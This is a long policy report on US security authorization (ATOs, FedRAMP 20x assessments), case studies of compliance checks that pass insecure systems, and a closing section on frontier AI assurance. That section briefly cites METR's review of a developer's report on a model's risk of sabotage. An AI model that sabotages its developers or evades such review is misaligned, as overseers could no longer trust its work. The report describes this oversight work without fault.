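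A program new to the process first has to find an official with the right authority and time available, and there is no central directory. The Air Force alone has had more than two dozen authorizing officials, each with a different area of responsibility and different paperwork. Some keep their forms on internal websites that the program can't open without credentials. A cybersecurity firm reviewed 20 of its projects and found that the process took up to 36 months and that waiting for credentials or access delayed more than half of them.

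A second service often repeats the assessment. Officials are supposed to reuse each other's assessments, a practice called reciprocity, but one official may want different controls from another, and a program may not be able to find or open the earlier package. Officials also gain little by relying on a colleague's judgment. In Carroll's words, "Reciprocity becomes replication with extra steps." This limits how much a cATO can help a factory like The Forge, because each ship that receives its software has its own ATO. The department plans to teach officials to trust cATOs, which implies that some of them don't.

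Officials also have good reasons to delay. The law holds them responsible for preventing breaches, and nobody penalizes them for slowness, so asking for one more document is safer for them than approving quickly. Program managers have the opposite incentive, because their superiors judge them on delivering working systems on time. The Department of Defense interviewed more than 75 leaders and practitioners, who commonly described officials as "biased to caution." One former intelligence officer quoted by Carroll believes that civilians died while critical software fixes waited for an ATO. That belief explains why some people in the military consider delay itself a danger.

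The study describes its own limits. It has no baseline figures for approval times, so it relies on government documents, testimony, news reports and the experiences of officials, program managers and contractors, and it follows an imaginary drone program through the process. Its chart of how the time is spent is an illustration based on practitioners' reports. Program managers also count approval time from the award of the contract, while officials count from the arrival of a complete package. The evidence gives good reason to think the early steps are a bottleneck, but it doesn't show how many days a given reform saved.

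Money is another obstacle. Several software factories told the Department of Defense that their funding didn't support the work expected of them, which left them short of staff. When programs share a factory's costs, the early ones pay much more if fewer join than planned. Staff shortages are more serious under a cATO, which relies on someone watching the dashboard for as long as the system runs.

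### The 2025 Construct and a law against delay

In September 2025 the department announced the Cybersecurity Risk Management Construct, its broadest reform so far. Katie Arrington, then the acting CIO, had said earlier that year that she was "blowing up the RMF." The Construct has ten principles, including automation, continuous monitoring, DevSecOps, reciprocity and a focus on critical controls. With these principles, the department is trying to make the conditions for a cATO part of ordinary practice.

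Carroll considers the approach too recent to judge. According to the study, it will probably help most with cloud applications that fit easily onto existing shared platforms, and less with commercial products not designed for government rules or with equipment, such as drones, that operates far from a data center. Publishing the critical controls would help newcomers, who now often learn what an official wants only after signing a contract.

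Congress tried to change the incentives with Section 1521 of the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026, which sets mandatory timelines for ATO decisions across the department. According to Carroll, it also creates an expedited review and appeal for programs whose approvals have stalled, makes officials justify delays in writing, and requires biannual reports to Congress on approvals, denials and the qualifications of the workforce. The law doesn't bind the intelligence agencies, so a military system that handles their most sensitive data may still have to wait for a second ATO.

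The reports could supply some of the missing figures on approval times. The timelines are riskier because an official with hundreds of systems and a handful of staff can meet a deadline by reviewing each system less carefully. That would look like an improvement if Congress saw only the approval times, so it would also need to see the results of later security tests.

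## How independent assessors test automated checks

The organization seeking approval usually writes its own automated checks. Under the older method, the assessor gathered the evidence, for example by testing the accounts of thirty former employees on the grant portal. Once a program tests every account each night, another sample of thirty adds little, so the assessor's main job is to find out whether the program gives the right answer.

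### Evidence that a measure exists and evidence that it works

FedRAMP's *Independent Verification and Validation* (2026), the ruleset for outside assessments, has applied to new 20x certifications since July 2026. It divides the work in two. In verification, the assessor confirms that the provider built what it documented. In validation, the assessor confirms that the result has the intended effect. (FedRAMP's rules on providers' own checks draw the line slightly differently and count "in place" as part of validation.)

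FedRAMP uses a firewall, which filters network traffic, to illustrate the difference between evidence of implementation and evidence of effect. Suppose a provider's documents state that its firewalls block certain traffic. To show implementation, the provider confirms that the blocking rules are in place, preferably by letting the assessor see how the settings reach the firewalls from a master copy. To show effect, it confirms that the firewalls stop that traffic, for example with figures on what they blocked and let through.

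Like the portal's login settings, firewall rules can be correct and still protect nothing, for example if engineers reroute the network around the firewall. Traffic figures would probably expose this, because the firewall would suddenly block very little. But a high count of blocked connections doesn't rule out a forbidden one that got in by another route. Assessors can test for this more directly by sending forbidden traffic from outside and checking whether it arrives. FedRAMP lets the assessor choose which test to use.

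### What the pilot required and what survived

FedRAMP's rules for the second 20x pilot required assessors to examine the automated and manual processes a provider uses to check itself. Assessors had to judge the effectiveness, completeness and integrity of these processes. On a reasonable reading, an effective check gives the right answer, a complete one tests every part of the requirement, and one with integrity is hard to tamper with. Assessors also had to judge coverage, including whether the checks reached everything in the provider's inventory.

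The final rules kept some of these duties and moved others into guidance, which is not binding.

| Pilot rule for assessors | Position under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|
| Examine the effectiveness, completeness and integrity of the provider's checks | Assessors must confirm that security measures work; advice on examining the checks is in guidance |
| Examine coverage, including the inventory | Guidance |
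| Do not rely on screenshots or other static output, except to judge the process that produces it | A note to the binding rules tells assessors not to review only documents or screenshots |
| Combine measurement with expert judgment, and record where each applies | Guidance; the ruleset recommends discussing decisions with the provider's experts and testing what they say |
| Give no overall recommendation | Still the practice where FedRAMP itself assesses the service |
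| Give advice unless it "might" compromise objectivity | Give advice unless it is "likely" to do so |

The most important difference is in the first row. The pilot explicitly required assessors to examine the provider's checks, while the final ruleset refers to the security measures. FedRAMP's guidance for 20x assessors covers much of what the final wording leaves out. It tells them not to "stop at the dashboard" and to trace important checks from the source data to the final report.

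According to FedRAMP's *What's Changing in 2026*, assessors must cover every applicable rule in each assessment, including those on persistent validation, the provider's repeated testing of its own security. An assessor therefore has to confirm at least that the automated checks run on schedule and that failures enter the repair process.

The ban on overall recommendations follows from a change in the law. FedRAMP's *Updating to 2026 Rules* explains that, under its 2011 founding memorandum, the program relied on outside firms to assess services. The 2022 law gave that job to FedRAMP, which may still use firms to "analyze, validate, and attest to" a provider's material. The assessor now reports what worked, what failed and what remains in dispute, and FedRAMP decides. An agency that sponsors a service under the older Rev5 process can still ask its assessor for a recommendation and screenshots.

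FedRAMP has also dropped the separate assessment plan and report for services it assesses itself. The provider puts the assessor's summaries into its own Security Decision Record, so the assessor has to check afterward that the provider didn't change the summaries' meaning.

### Reviewing one check from start to finish

Suppose the company that hosts the grant portal claims that every administrator must use a second factor to log in, and that a nightly program confirms this. The program and the numbers below are invented.

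```python
def nightly_check():
    try:
        accounts = login_service.list_admin_accounts()
    except TimeoutError:
        return load_last_result()
    failing = [a for a in accounts if not a.requires_second_factor]
    return "fail" if failing else "pass"
```

The assessor starts by reading the code and finds two defects that a screenshot of the dashboard wouldn't reveal. First, if the login service doesn't respond in time, the program returns the last result it stored, so if the connection broke permanently, the dashboard could show the same old "pass" every night. Second, if the service returned an empty list, no account would fail the check, so the result would also be "pass."

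FedRAMP requires assessors to inspect security measures at a technical level, including the underlying code "as appropriate." It advises assessors to review the code of the automated check too, but doesn't always require it. Schellman's *FedRAMP 20x Decoded* (2026), an interview with the head of the assessment firm's federal practice, describes assessors reviewing scripts and code live instead of requesting evidence in advance. Most providers are only partly automated, so the assessor also has to record where the automation stops and whether its results are accurate.

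Next, the assessor compares the program's scope with an inventory. The login service lists 612 administrator accounts, but a search of the servers finds 618. The other six are emergency accounts for when the login service is down. They are among the host's most powerful accounts and accept a password alone, so the host's claim is false. The pilot rules required this comparison, and the 2026 guidance recommends it. Schellman applies a similar test to providers that claim full automation, for example by asking whether a check on second factors covers every login route.

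The assessor then asks the host to introduce a known fault, which engineers call fault injection. The host creates an administrator account with no real permissions and exempts it from the second factor. The next run should return "fail," then "pass" again once the host removes the exemption. The host also cuts the program's connection to the login service, and the program returns the previous night's "pass," which confirms the defect in the code.

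Planting a fault in a live system creates a small weakness, so the test must be short and use a harmless account. Testing on a copy is safer, but the copy may not have the same settings or connections.

No rule in the 2026 ruleset requires fault injection. The nearest precedent is FedRAMP's *Phase 2 Pilot Assessment*, which asked whether an automated check would fail when the provider missed its success criteria, and whether anyone had tested or observed this. An assessor could answer from the record of a past failure, which is weaker evidence than fault injection because it covers only the kind of fault that happened to occur.

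Finally, the assessor checks how the provider responds to the failed result. The result should reach the engineer on call, who should log it, rate it and start a repair. If the engineers expect the test, it shows only that the message arrives. Telling just one manager in advance gives a better idea of how the engineers would respond to a real failure. Providers must treat failed checks as vulnerabilities, and assessors must examine whether they do. Assessors can use past records for this, so following a planted fault through to its repair is good practice rather than a requirement.

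FedRAMP advises assessors to distinguish between a sound check that has found a real weakness and a check that gives unreliable results. If the host's program had reported the six emergency accounts, the assessor would have recorded a security problem and a working check. It didn't report them, so the host has both a security problem and a check that can't detect it.

### Why a yearly assessment remains

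The host's program runs every night, and it would miss the six emergency accounts each time. Running a check more often keeps its results current but doesn't correct a mistake in its design. Someone outside the team that wrote the check is more likely to notice what it leaves out.

FedRAMP requires an independent assessment at least once a year in Classes B, C and D. On the 20x route, each assessment must cover every Key Security Indicator. In Class A, a yearly FedRAMP assessment is optional, and the provider follows the audit schedule of the security framework it already uses. On the Rev5 route, the next assessment must include any control with a negative finding, and FedRAMP recommends covering all the controls every time instead of spreading some over three years.

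The ruleset gives no reason for the one-year interval. An engineer could break the nightly program the week after the assessor leaves, and no outsider would have to look at the code again for almost a year. The next assessor could reduce this risk by reviewing every change to the checks since the last visit.

### Who pays the assessor, and who gives the advice

Cloud providers hire and pay their own assessors, so an assessor that wants next year's contract has an incentive not to upset its client. FedRAMP's *Independent Assessment Services* explains that providers pay so that taxpayers don't bear the cost of the initial assessment. One provider told GAO that it paid its assessor about $367,000.

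ProPublica, a nonprofit news organization, reports that Microsoft used the firm Kratos to "shepherd it through" its initial government approvals and to handle annual assessments afterward. A separate ProPublica investigation found that FedRAMP authorized Microsoft's GCC High, a cloud product for sensitive government data, despite years of concerns about its security. ProPublica calls the way assessors are paid a potential conflict of interest. This payment arrangement alone doesn't prove that money influenced a particular assessment.

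FedRAMP relies partly on accreditation to keep assessors honest. FedRAMP (2026) recognizes only firms accredited by the American Association for Laboratory Accreditation, which reviews them every year and reassesses them fully every two years. Assessors must not let a provider's demands influence their findings. FedRAMP can order corrective action or revoke a firm's recognition, and a second revocation is permanent.

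Price data might show whether providers favor cheap assessors, but FedRAMP won't collect it. In *Outcome from RFC-0019 Reporting Assessment Costs* (2026), FedRAMP dropped a plan to make providers and assessors report what assessments cost. A week later, it also dropped a plan to publish prices in its marketplace. According to FedRAMP (2026), nearly all the agencies that commented liked the idea and nearly all the companies objected.

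Advice creates a second conflict, because an assessor may judge its own suggestions. A firm that has consulted on a cloud service can't assess that service for the next two years. FedRAMP waived this rule for the second pilot and let assessors use tools they had developed themselves. The waiting period is back, but assessors may still give general advice during an assessment.

An assessor can't tell a provider "if you implement it like this then you will pass." In the example, the assessor could point out that the nightly program ignores emergency accounts, but could not write the corrected program and then approve it. Many cases will fall in between, such as when an assessor explains the repair in so much detail that the provider only has to type it in.

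### Who can read the code, and how deeply to test

FedRAMP acknowledges that 20x assessments need different skills from older ones. There seems to be no public count of assessors who can review code well enough to find the defects in the nightly program. Accreditation doesn't show which assessors can do this. FedRAMP has noted that neither accreditation nor its own recognition process tests a firm's knowledge of FedRAMP. The 2026 recognition rules leave staff qualifications to the accreditation body's requirements and include no separate qualification for 20x.

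Some accredited firms may have little practice at assessment. During a public comment period, several admitted that they had paid for accreditation only so they could sell advice. FedRAMP now requires each firm to complete at least two assessments every two years. This will remove inactive firms, but two assessments are not much experience, and neither has to involve 20x.

A shortage of capable assessors would matter more as providers automate more. Schellman reports that FedRAMP turned back pilot packages that were less than about 70% automated. The figure is secondhand and comes from a firm that sells assessments, but any such threshold gives providers a reason to overstate their automation, and an assessor who can't understand the code would have trouble challenging the claim.

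Even skilled assessors in the pilot were unsure how deeply to test. FedRAMP concluded that they needed more specific guidance and has since published some. The guidance lists what to trace but sets no minimum depth of testing. An assessor who read the nightly program for ten minutes and one who spent a day planting faults to test it could both report that they had reviewed it.

FedRAMP also forbids "ghost rules," meaning demands that appear nowhere in its written requirements. The ban protects providers from an assessor's personal preferences. It also means an assessor can't present fault injection as a FedRAMP requirement. To ask for it, the assessor would have to argue that the host's other evidence doesn't show that the check works.

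### What GAO found about assessors

GAO's *Cloud Computing Security* (2019) examined authorizations at four agencies. At three, the assessment reports did not fully summarize the results of control tests, so an official could not tell from the report how well each control had performed. Agency officials blamed some of the problems GAO found on unclear FedRAMP guidance. The three agencies later corrected the reports, and GAO closed its five recommendations about them by the end of fiscal year 2023.

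Three of the 13 cloud providers that GAO selected for *Cloud Security* (2024) reported problems with assessors. Two said that assessors interpreted FedRAMP's requirements inconsistently, and one of them added that a strict reading could raise its costs significantly. The third had trouble finding an assessor that matched its "priorities and budget," which also shows how freely providers can shop around. GAO cautions that these views don't represent providers as a whole.

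FedRAMP told GAO that it had updated its training for assessors in August 2023 and required them to complete it before doing any assessment work. It also planned to start checking in October 2023 whether assessment teams had qualified staff. The 2026 rules go further and treat work by unqualified staff as invalid. None of the three recommendations in GAO's 2024 report concerned assessors.

These measures address who does the work more than whether the assessors' conclusions are right. GAO based its 2024 findings on questionnaires, interviews and documents, so the findings can't show how often an assessor approves a check that doesn't work. Measuring that rate would require a second team to repeat a sample of finished assessments, ideally on systems with known faults.

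## How automated compliance turns into box-checking

Nobody can tell how often assessors approve insecure systems in ordinary work, because nobody knows in advance which systems are insecure. To avoid this problem, Rahaman, Wang and Yao (2020), in *Security Certification in Payment Card Industry*, built an insecure online shop and asked six commercial scanning services to certify it, and all six did.

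Auditors and researchers have found several other ways for a system to pass its checks without having the protection they are meant to verify. Sometimes the test is weak, or a good test doesn't cover part of the system or enforces an incomplete rule.

### A certificate for a shop full of known flaws

Any business that handles card payments has to meet the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard (PCI DSS), which the card companies set through a joint council. Only businesses with more than a million transactions a year may need an on-site audit. Most online shops are smaller and just have to pass a remote scan and fill in a questionnaire every three months.

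Rahaman and colleagues planted 35 flaws in their test shop. A remote scan could in principle detect 29 of them, and the council's rules require a shop to fix 26 of those 29 before it can pass. The researchers ordered a scan from each service, fixed only what the service required, and repeated this until they had a certificate.

| Scanning service | Approved by the council | Flaws found in the first scan (of 29) | Flaws left when certified |
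|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Yes | 21 | 7 |
| 1 and 4 (same scanning system) | Yes | 17 | 18 |
| 5 | Yes | 16 | 15 |
| 6 | No | 16 | 20 |
| 3 | No | 7 | 25 |

Even the strictest service certified a shop with seven flaws that the rules require shops to fix. None of the services detected that the shop sent login details over the internet without encryption, or that an attacker could send commands to the database through two login forms. They did try to find such flaws. The system that services 1 and 4 share sent the shop 147,038 requests over more than three hours, so a long activity log is poor evidence that a scanner works.

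Weak tests were only part of the problem. All six services detected that anyone on the internet could reach the shop's database, which should be an automatic failure under the council's guidelines, but four labeled the finding low-risk or informational and issued the certificate. A bank that asked for the full scan report as well as the certificate could have seen the exposed database listed.

One service's experimental test for database attacks raised a false alarm because of the way the shop handled different currencies. The researchers had to change code that had nothing wrong with it to get the certificate.

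They then ran 17 harmless tests on 1,203 real websites that take card payments, and found at least one must-fix flaw on 1,031, or 86%. The researchers assumed that most of these sites had passed a scan, because banks require one, but they couldn't confirm it for each site. Much of the total comes from one flaw, as about 63% of the sites loaded scripts from elsewhere without checking that nobody had altered them. Only 5% exposed a database.

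A scanning service, like an independent assessor under FedRAMP, may lose customers if it fails too many of them. The council tries to counter this incentive by testing scanners before it approves them, and by removing some after complaints. It told the researchers that it keeps changing its test sites so scanners can't learn to pass them. The results for the approved services suggest these measures haven't been enough, although six services are a small sample.

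### Answers that nobody verifies

No remote scanner could detect the other six planted flaws, because they concerned how the shop stored data. For example, it kept full card numbers unencrypted in its database. The council relies on the questionnaire for flaws like these.

Rahaman and colleagues sorted the 340 questions in the most comprehensive version, which is for shops that store or process card data. They found that 271 questions concerned company policies or the capabilities of the shop's software, which an outside scanner can't verify. A scanner could verify 31 of the other 69. On the remaining 309 questions, or 91% of the total, a shop without an on-site audit passes based on its own unverified answers.

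The researchers found no direct legal penalty for a false answer. A card company may fine a shop for breaking the rules, but usually only after a breach has exposed the problem. This doesn't show how many shops give false answers, and some shop owners who do may believe their answers are true because, for example, they don't know that a plug-in is saving card numbers.

A "yes" with no record behind it is the warning sign of box-checking. Compliance software can make this harder to see, because a dashboard may show the same green mark for an owner's unsupported answer as for an automated test run last night. Like FedRAMP's rule on description length, the software may check only that somebody filled in the box.

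### Scores that cover only what the tools can measure

The State Department instead scored only what its tools could measure. By 2010 its iPost application was giving embassies and offices letter grades for computer security, based on automated scans. Other agencies admired it, and the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) based part of its design for federal monitoring on State's scoring.

iPost added points for each weakness on a computer, such as a missing security update or an old password, so a higher score meant higher risk. It then averaged the scores of all the computers at a site and turned the average into a grade.

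According to GAO's *State Has Taken Steps to Implement a Continuous Monitoring Application* (2011), iPost scored only computers that ran Windows. The network's firewalls, databases, and about 5,000 routers and switches did not affect grades. The scores also left out physical security, background checks on staff and plans for emergencies. State Department officials said they had started with what existing tools could measure so they could launch the system quickly.

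Coverage was patchy even among the Windows computers. GAO examined 120 weekly scans, covering 15 sites over eight weeks in the summer of 2010. Only 7% of the scans reached every Windows computer at the site, and 28% reached fewer than 40% of them. At ten of the sites, at least one scan reached no computers. Some computers were off when the scanner tried them, and others had addresses outside the range it searched.

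The scoring rules penalized missing data only lightly. A serious flaw could add 10 points to a computer's score. A computer that the vulnerability scanner had missed for 15 days received 5 points, plus 1 for each further week. iPost kept a missed computer's old results for a while, then deleted them. Suppose a computer had three flaws worth 10 points each and then dropped out of the scans. If iPost had deleted the old results by day 29, those 30 points would have become 7, even though all three flaws remained.

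GAO also found that a score could fall without anyone fixing anything. The State Department curved the scores for fairness. It moved weaknesses that local staff couldn't fix onto another office's score, and it sometimes moved responsibility for overseas computers to a domestic office. GAO therefore warned that a lower score did not necessarily mean lower risk.

FedTech (2012), a trade publication, reported a claim that continuous monitoring had produced a "factor-of-10 reduction of risk" at the department. If that figure came from iPost scores, GAO's warning applies, and some of the drop could reflect changes in the scoring.

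The number of monitored computers in iPost's reports ranged from about 84,000 to 121,000. A reviewer who sees totals that far apart should find out which computers are missing before paying attention to the grades.

### Inventories that list the same device twice

DHS's Continuous Diagnostics and Mitigation program (CDM) starts each agency's monitoring with a hardware inventory. The rest of the monitoring depends on that inventory, since a tool can't check the settings of a device that isn't listed. DHS has estimated that the program will cost $10.9 billion through 2031.

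GAO's *DHS and Selected Agencies Need to Address Shortcomings* (2020) covers three agencies that use the program: the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the Indian Health Service and the Small Business Administration. GAO chose agencies that had made good progress in acquiring the tools, so these three should have been among the better prepared. GAO cautions that they don't represent the whole government.

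At one of the three, the tools had given two or more identifiers to about 40% of the devices in one part of its operations. In a hypothetical office with 1,000 devices, 100 lack a security update, so the true failure rate is 10%. If 400 of the updated devices each have two identifiers, the dashboard counts 1,400 devices and shows a failure rate of about 7%. If the devices that lack the update are counted twice instead, the rate looks worse than it is.

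The inventories also had gaps. CDM treats a device as authorized only if the tools link it to one of the agency's approved systems. The Indian Health Service had documented which devices belonged to which systems, but in a format the tools couldn't readily use. As a result, the tools linked none of its hardware to a system, and the agency would have had trouble using them to tell an intruder's laptop from an authorized device.

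None of the three agencies' tools recorded when someone fixed a vulnerability, so staff could waste time on problems that colleagues had already solved. DHS had told agencies and their contractors in March 2019 to fix duplicate identifiers, but the duplicates remained in April 2020.

A reviewer could have discovered much of this by asking the security staff which tools they used each day. All three agencies had a CDM dashboard full of data and sent data to a federal dashboard, but none used its own dashboard to make security decisions. FAA staff told GAO that the information was too poor to use and that they relied on other tools.

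DHS and the agencies accepted all of GAO's recommendations. Five years later, GAO's *Network Monitoring Program Needs Further Guidance and Actions* (2025) finds that the program has met two of its four goals but still lacks sufficient guidance on network security and data protection.

### Rules that leave gaps even when everyone obeys them

With a complete inventory and accurate tests, an organization can show that it follows the rules as written. *Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) examined what could still go wrong if an organization complied perfectly. Six researchers read line by line through three US standards for protecting tax records, card payments and the computers that run the power grid. They found 148 security concerns and asked four experts who worked with these standards to judge 49 of them.

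| Standard | Controls | Concerns found | Judged by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax records (IRS Publication 1075) | 309 | 81 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Card payments (PCI DSS) | 851 | 46 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Power grid (NERC CIP 007-6) | 79 | 21 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |

Experts marked a concern as confirmed if they had seen it cause problems in practice, and as plausible if it could cause problems elsewhere. They confirmed 36 of 49 concerns, but that rate doesn't carry over to all 148 because the researchers gave priority to the most serious ones. The rate also varied widely between standards. The power grid expert, who had helped write those rules, confirmed only one concern in nine and pointed out that companion standards help protect the same equipment. The researchers had deliberately read each document on its own.

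Automation would leave many of the gaps in place. The tax standard included instructions for restoring a system from a backup after an attack but didn't require staff to check that the backup was clean. A program could confirm every night that a recent backup exists and can be restored, but restoring it might also bring back the attacker's software.

Automation can spread a bad rule. The tax standard required staff to change their passwords regularly, which tends to make people write them down near their desks. iPost enforced a similar rule across the State Department by adding a point for each day past 60 that a password went unchanged, unless the user logged in with a smart card.

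Some compliance rules give organizations a reason to do less security monitoring. Two PCI DSS audit checks applied only to businesses with certain kinds of monitoring in place, so a business that feared failing the checks could avoid them by removing the monitoring. The researchers considered this case low-risk. The power grid expert described a similar incentive with higher stakes. Power companies were reluctant to add equipment for collecting security logs, partly because each new device was another potential source of fines.

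Reviewers can often spot a weak rule by its wording. The researchers found undefined terms such as "significant change" and "when feasible", repairs with no deadline, and tasks assigned to no one. An engineer who turns such a rule into a test has to invent the missing value, and the dashboard then shows a pass against a limit that no official chose. Another sign is a rise in the number of "not applicable" results shortly before an audit.

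Many organizations do more than the rules require. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) studied organizations that add their own protections to fill gaps in the rules. The experts on the tax standard rejected two of the concerns because New York City, where they worked, already had stronger practices. But a test based on the standard would also pass an organization without those practices.

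### A signing key that outlived its retirement date

In May and June 2023, hackers with ties to the Chinese government broke into Exchange Online, Microsoft's cloud email service. They read the mail of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. State and Commerce used the service for official email, which requires an authorization to operate (ATO) under federal rules.

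The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) explains how the hackers got into Exchange Online. The board was a panel of government and industry experts that investigated major incidents. Exchange Online admits anyone who presents a valid token, a piece of data that Microsoft's login system signs with a secret key. The hackers had obtained a signing key created in 2016, so they could sign their own tokens. When the board finished its review, Microsoft still didn't know how or when they had obtained the key.

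The stolen key was meant for consumer accounts and should not have opened the mailboxes of businesses and government agencies, but another flaw allowed it to. Microsoft had also planned to retire the key in March 2021 but postponed doing so.

The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the intrusion was preventable, and blamed a series of errors and an inadequate security culture at Microsoft. Other cloud companies had protections that Microsoft lacked. The service's approvals gave customers no warning of a weakness that let intruders open almost any mailbox on it, though the break-in doesn't prove that an assessor passed a faulty check. The board recommended that the government update FedRAMP and create a process for special reviews of approved services after very serious incidents.

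A very simple program that compared active keys with their planned retirement dates would have flagged the overdue key every day from April 2021 on. A test of effectiveness, like the login test on the grant portal, could also have presented a token signed with a consumer key to a business mailbox and checked whether the service refused it.

Microsoft learned of the intrusion from a customer, the State Department. The department's security staff had written their own alert based on a log of mailbox access, and it went off in June 2023. The alert had raised false alarms before, and the activity could have been normal, but they investigated anyway. They had the log only because the department paid for a premium license.

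### Warning signs and what to ask for

A reviewer can look for most of these problems without special tools. The table lists the signs from the six cases and, for each one, a request the reviewer can make to help settle whether the problem is present.

| Warning sign | Where it appeared | What to ask for |
|---|---|---|
| A certificate comes with serious findings that nobody fixed | Payment-card scans | The full scan report, with a reason for each finding the scanner let pass |
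| A "yes" has no record behind it | Payment-card questionnaire | The records for a few answers that the reviewer picks |
| A score comes without a coverage figure | iPost | The number of items expected, reached and excluded in each recent scan |
| A score improves after an exception, a transfer or a new formula | iPost | The same score under the old rules |
| Two counts of the same equipment disagree | iPost | A third count from purchasing or network records |
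| Security staff don't use the dashboard | CDM | The tool they use instead, and a recent decision they based on it |
| A rule has no deadline, threshold or responsible person | *Compliance Cautions* | The value in the test, and the name of whoever approved it |
| More results become "not applicable" before an audit | *Compliance Cautions* | A list of protections removed since the last audit |
| Something stays in use past its planned end date | Exchange Online | The approval for the delay, and the new date |
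| Customers find problems before the provider does | Exchange Online | The provider's record of who first noticed each recent incident |

None of these signs proves that a system is insecure. For example, two counts may differ because one includes computers in storage. A reviewer who gets a quick, specific explanation can usually move on.

### The case for automated checks

Supporters of automation can reply that manual audits fail in the same ways, and that those failures take longer to notice. Auditors certified the retailer Target under PCI DSS in September 2013, two months before a breach exposed 40 million payment cards.

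Many organizations also do the required security work shortly before an audit and then neglect it until the next one, according to Stevens and colleagues. New York City's compliance team spent about four months getting ready for a review of its tax data, and power companies often spend a year preparing for an audit that lasts a week. A check that runs every night makes it much harder to leave the work until just before an audit.

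iPost, for all its gaps, was a clear improvement on what came before. State had been testing the security of its main unclassified network every three years, and iPost gave staff new information on tens of thousands of computers at least every two weeks. GAO found that officials could identify and fix weaknesses faster as a result. Of the 40 officials who answered its survey, 31 looked at iPost at least once a week.

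State also objected to the auditors' standard. Its chief financial officer, James Millette, wrote in a letter quoted in Nextgov's *GAO raps State's computer security monitoring program* (2011) that covering every area that affects security, as GAO suggested, was "impossible and impracticable." That is a fair defense of starting with part of the network, but a weaker one of using a single letter grade, because a manager who sees an "A" has no way of knowing that the grade excludes routers.

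Another argument for automation is that its failures leave a record. The scanner had logged which computers it reached, so GAO could calculate that only 7% of the scans were complete. An inspector who skips a room rarely writes that down. But the advantage depends on keeping the records. iPost overwrote its detailed results with each new scan, so its users couldn't tell whether coverage was getting better or worse.

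Automation also changes the scale of a mistake. Ten inspectors will read a rule in different ways, and some will get it right. If one engineer misreads it while writing a test, every system that uses the test gets the same wrong result. A correction can spread just as quickly, but only after somebody notices the error.

### Whether continuous checks lead to fewer breaches

The evidence from these investigations and FedRAMP's 20x pilots supports the claim that frequent checks help staff find and fix known weaknesses sooner. That probably prevents some breaches, but these sources give no estimate of how many. None of them compared the number of breaches at organizations that check their security continuously with the number at similar organizations that don't. GAO relied on interviews, a survey and scan data to judge whether State was fixing weaknesses faster, Rahaman and colleagues counted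 flaws, and Stevens and colleagues counted gaps in the rules.

A simple count of breaches could also be misleading. The State Department was the first victim to discover the Exchange Online intrusion because it had better logs and its own alert. If Microsoft had not traced the other victims, the count would have shown one breach at the department with the best monitoring and none at the 21 other organizations. Organizations that adopt continuous checks early may also have better staff and larger budgets, which would make the checks look more effective than they are.

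Breaches are also rare enough that a fair comparison requires many systems. Suppose one system in ten suffers a serious breach each year, and continuous checks cut this rate in half. Researchers would need to follow about 435 systems in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual level of statistical confidence. With a lower breach rate or a smaller effect, they would need many more.

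A more practical study would use outside testers. An agency introducing continuous checks in stages could choose at random which systems get them first. Testers who don't know which systems have the checks would then try to break into all of them and record how often they succeed and how long the defenders take to notice. The agency could also plant harmless flaws, as the researchers did in their online shop, and measure how many the checks find and how quickly staff repair them.

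## Which features suit frontier AI assurance and which do not

An agency can plant a harmless flaw in a grant portal to test whether its checks find it, because engineers know what a flaw in a portal looks like. Developers of frontier AI models are often less sure what flaws to look for. But they also test one version of a system and then keep changing it, which is the problem that turned the government against three-year approvals.

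Frontier AI assurance means showing with evidence that a model is safe enough to train, use or release. In the United States, no official has to sign anything like an ATO before a company trains or releases a model. The company decides whether to proceed, publishes some of its reasons and increasingly lets outsiders examine the rest.

### What developers publish and what the law requires

A safety framework is a rulebook a company writes for itself, listing dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, and the protections it will add before it uses or sells a model that has them. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI began rewriting its version, the Preparedness Framework, in August 2026, after its Astra model came close to a critical threshold for cyber abilities. OpenAI may have had good reasons for the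 rewrite, but a cloud provider can't revise NIST's catalog when its service gets close to a limit.

A system card describes the tests a company ran on one model and their results, but it can list dozens of scores without explaining which conclusion each one supports. A safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, has to connect each result it cites to a conclusion.

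To keep such an argument current, Cârlan and colleagues (2024) proposed, in an early paper called *Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI*, software that links a developer's claims to measurements and helps people revise the claims when the measurements change. Companies have since taken up written risk arguments more readily than the automation. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and tied its conclusions to the version of 11 February 2026. Staff tracked the versions by hand, and METR (2026) wrote a second review for the version of 3 March and promised another if the public text changed materially.

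OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) goes further and recommends requiring structured safety documents before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and doubts that they can yet match the rigor of those for aircraft or nuclear plants. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists obstacles to keeping safety cases up to date: too much live data, the difficulty of revising an argument automatically when a model's behavior changes, and a lack of common standards and tools.

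Two sets of public rules add duties to report and update. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act. California's SB 53 is a statute whose main duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The table gives the rules as adopted in 2025.

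| Duty | EU code of practice | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Assess it at least every 12 months | Review it at least once a year; publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| Report on a model | Give it to the EU's AI Office by release; update it if its reasoning no longer holds, and at least every six months for the company's most capable models, with some exceptions | Publish it when releasing a new or substantially modified model |
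| Serious incidents | First report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

Both sets of rules combine scheduled reviews with reviews triggered by specific events, as NIST's guidance on ongoing authorization does. Neither set requires anything like FedRAMP's three-day cycle of automated checks.

### Evaluators who work inside the companies

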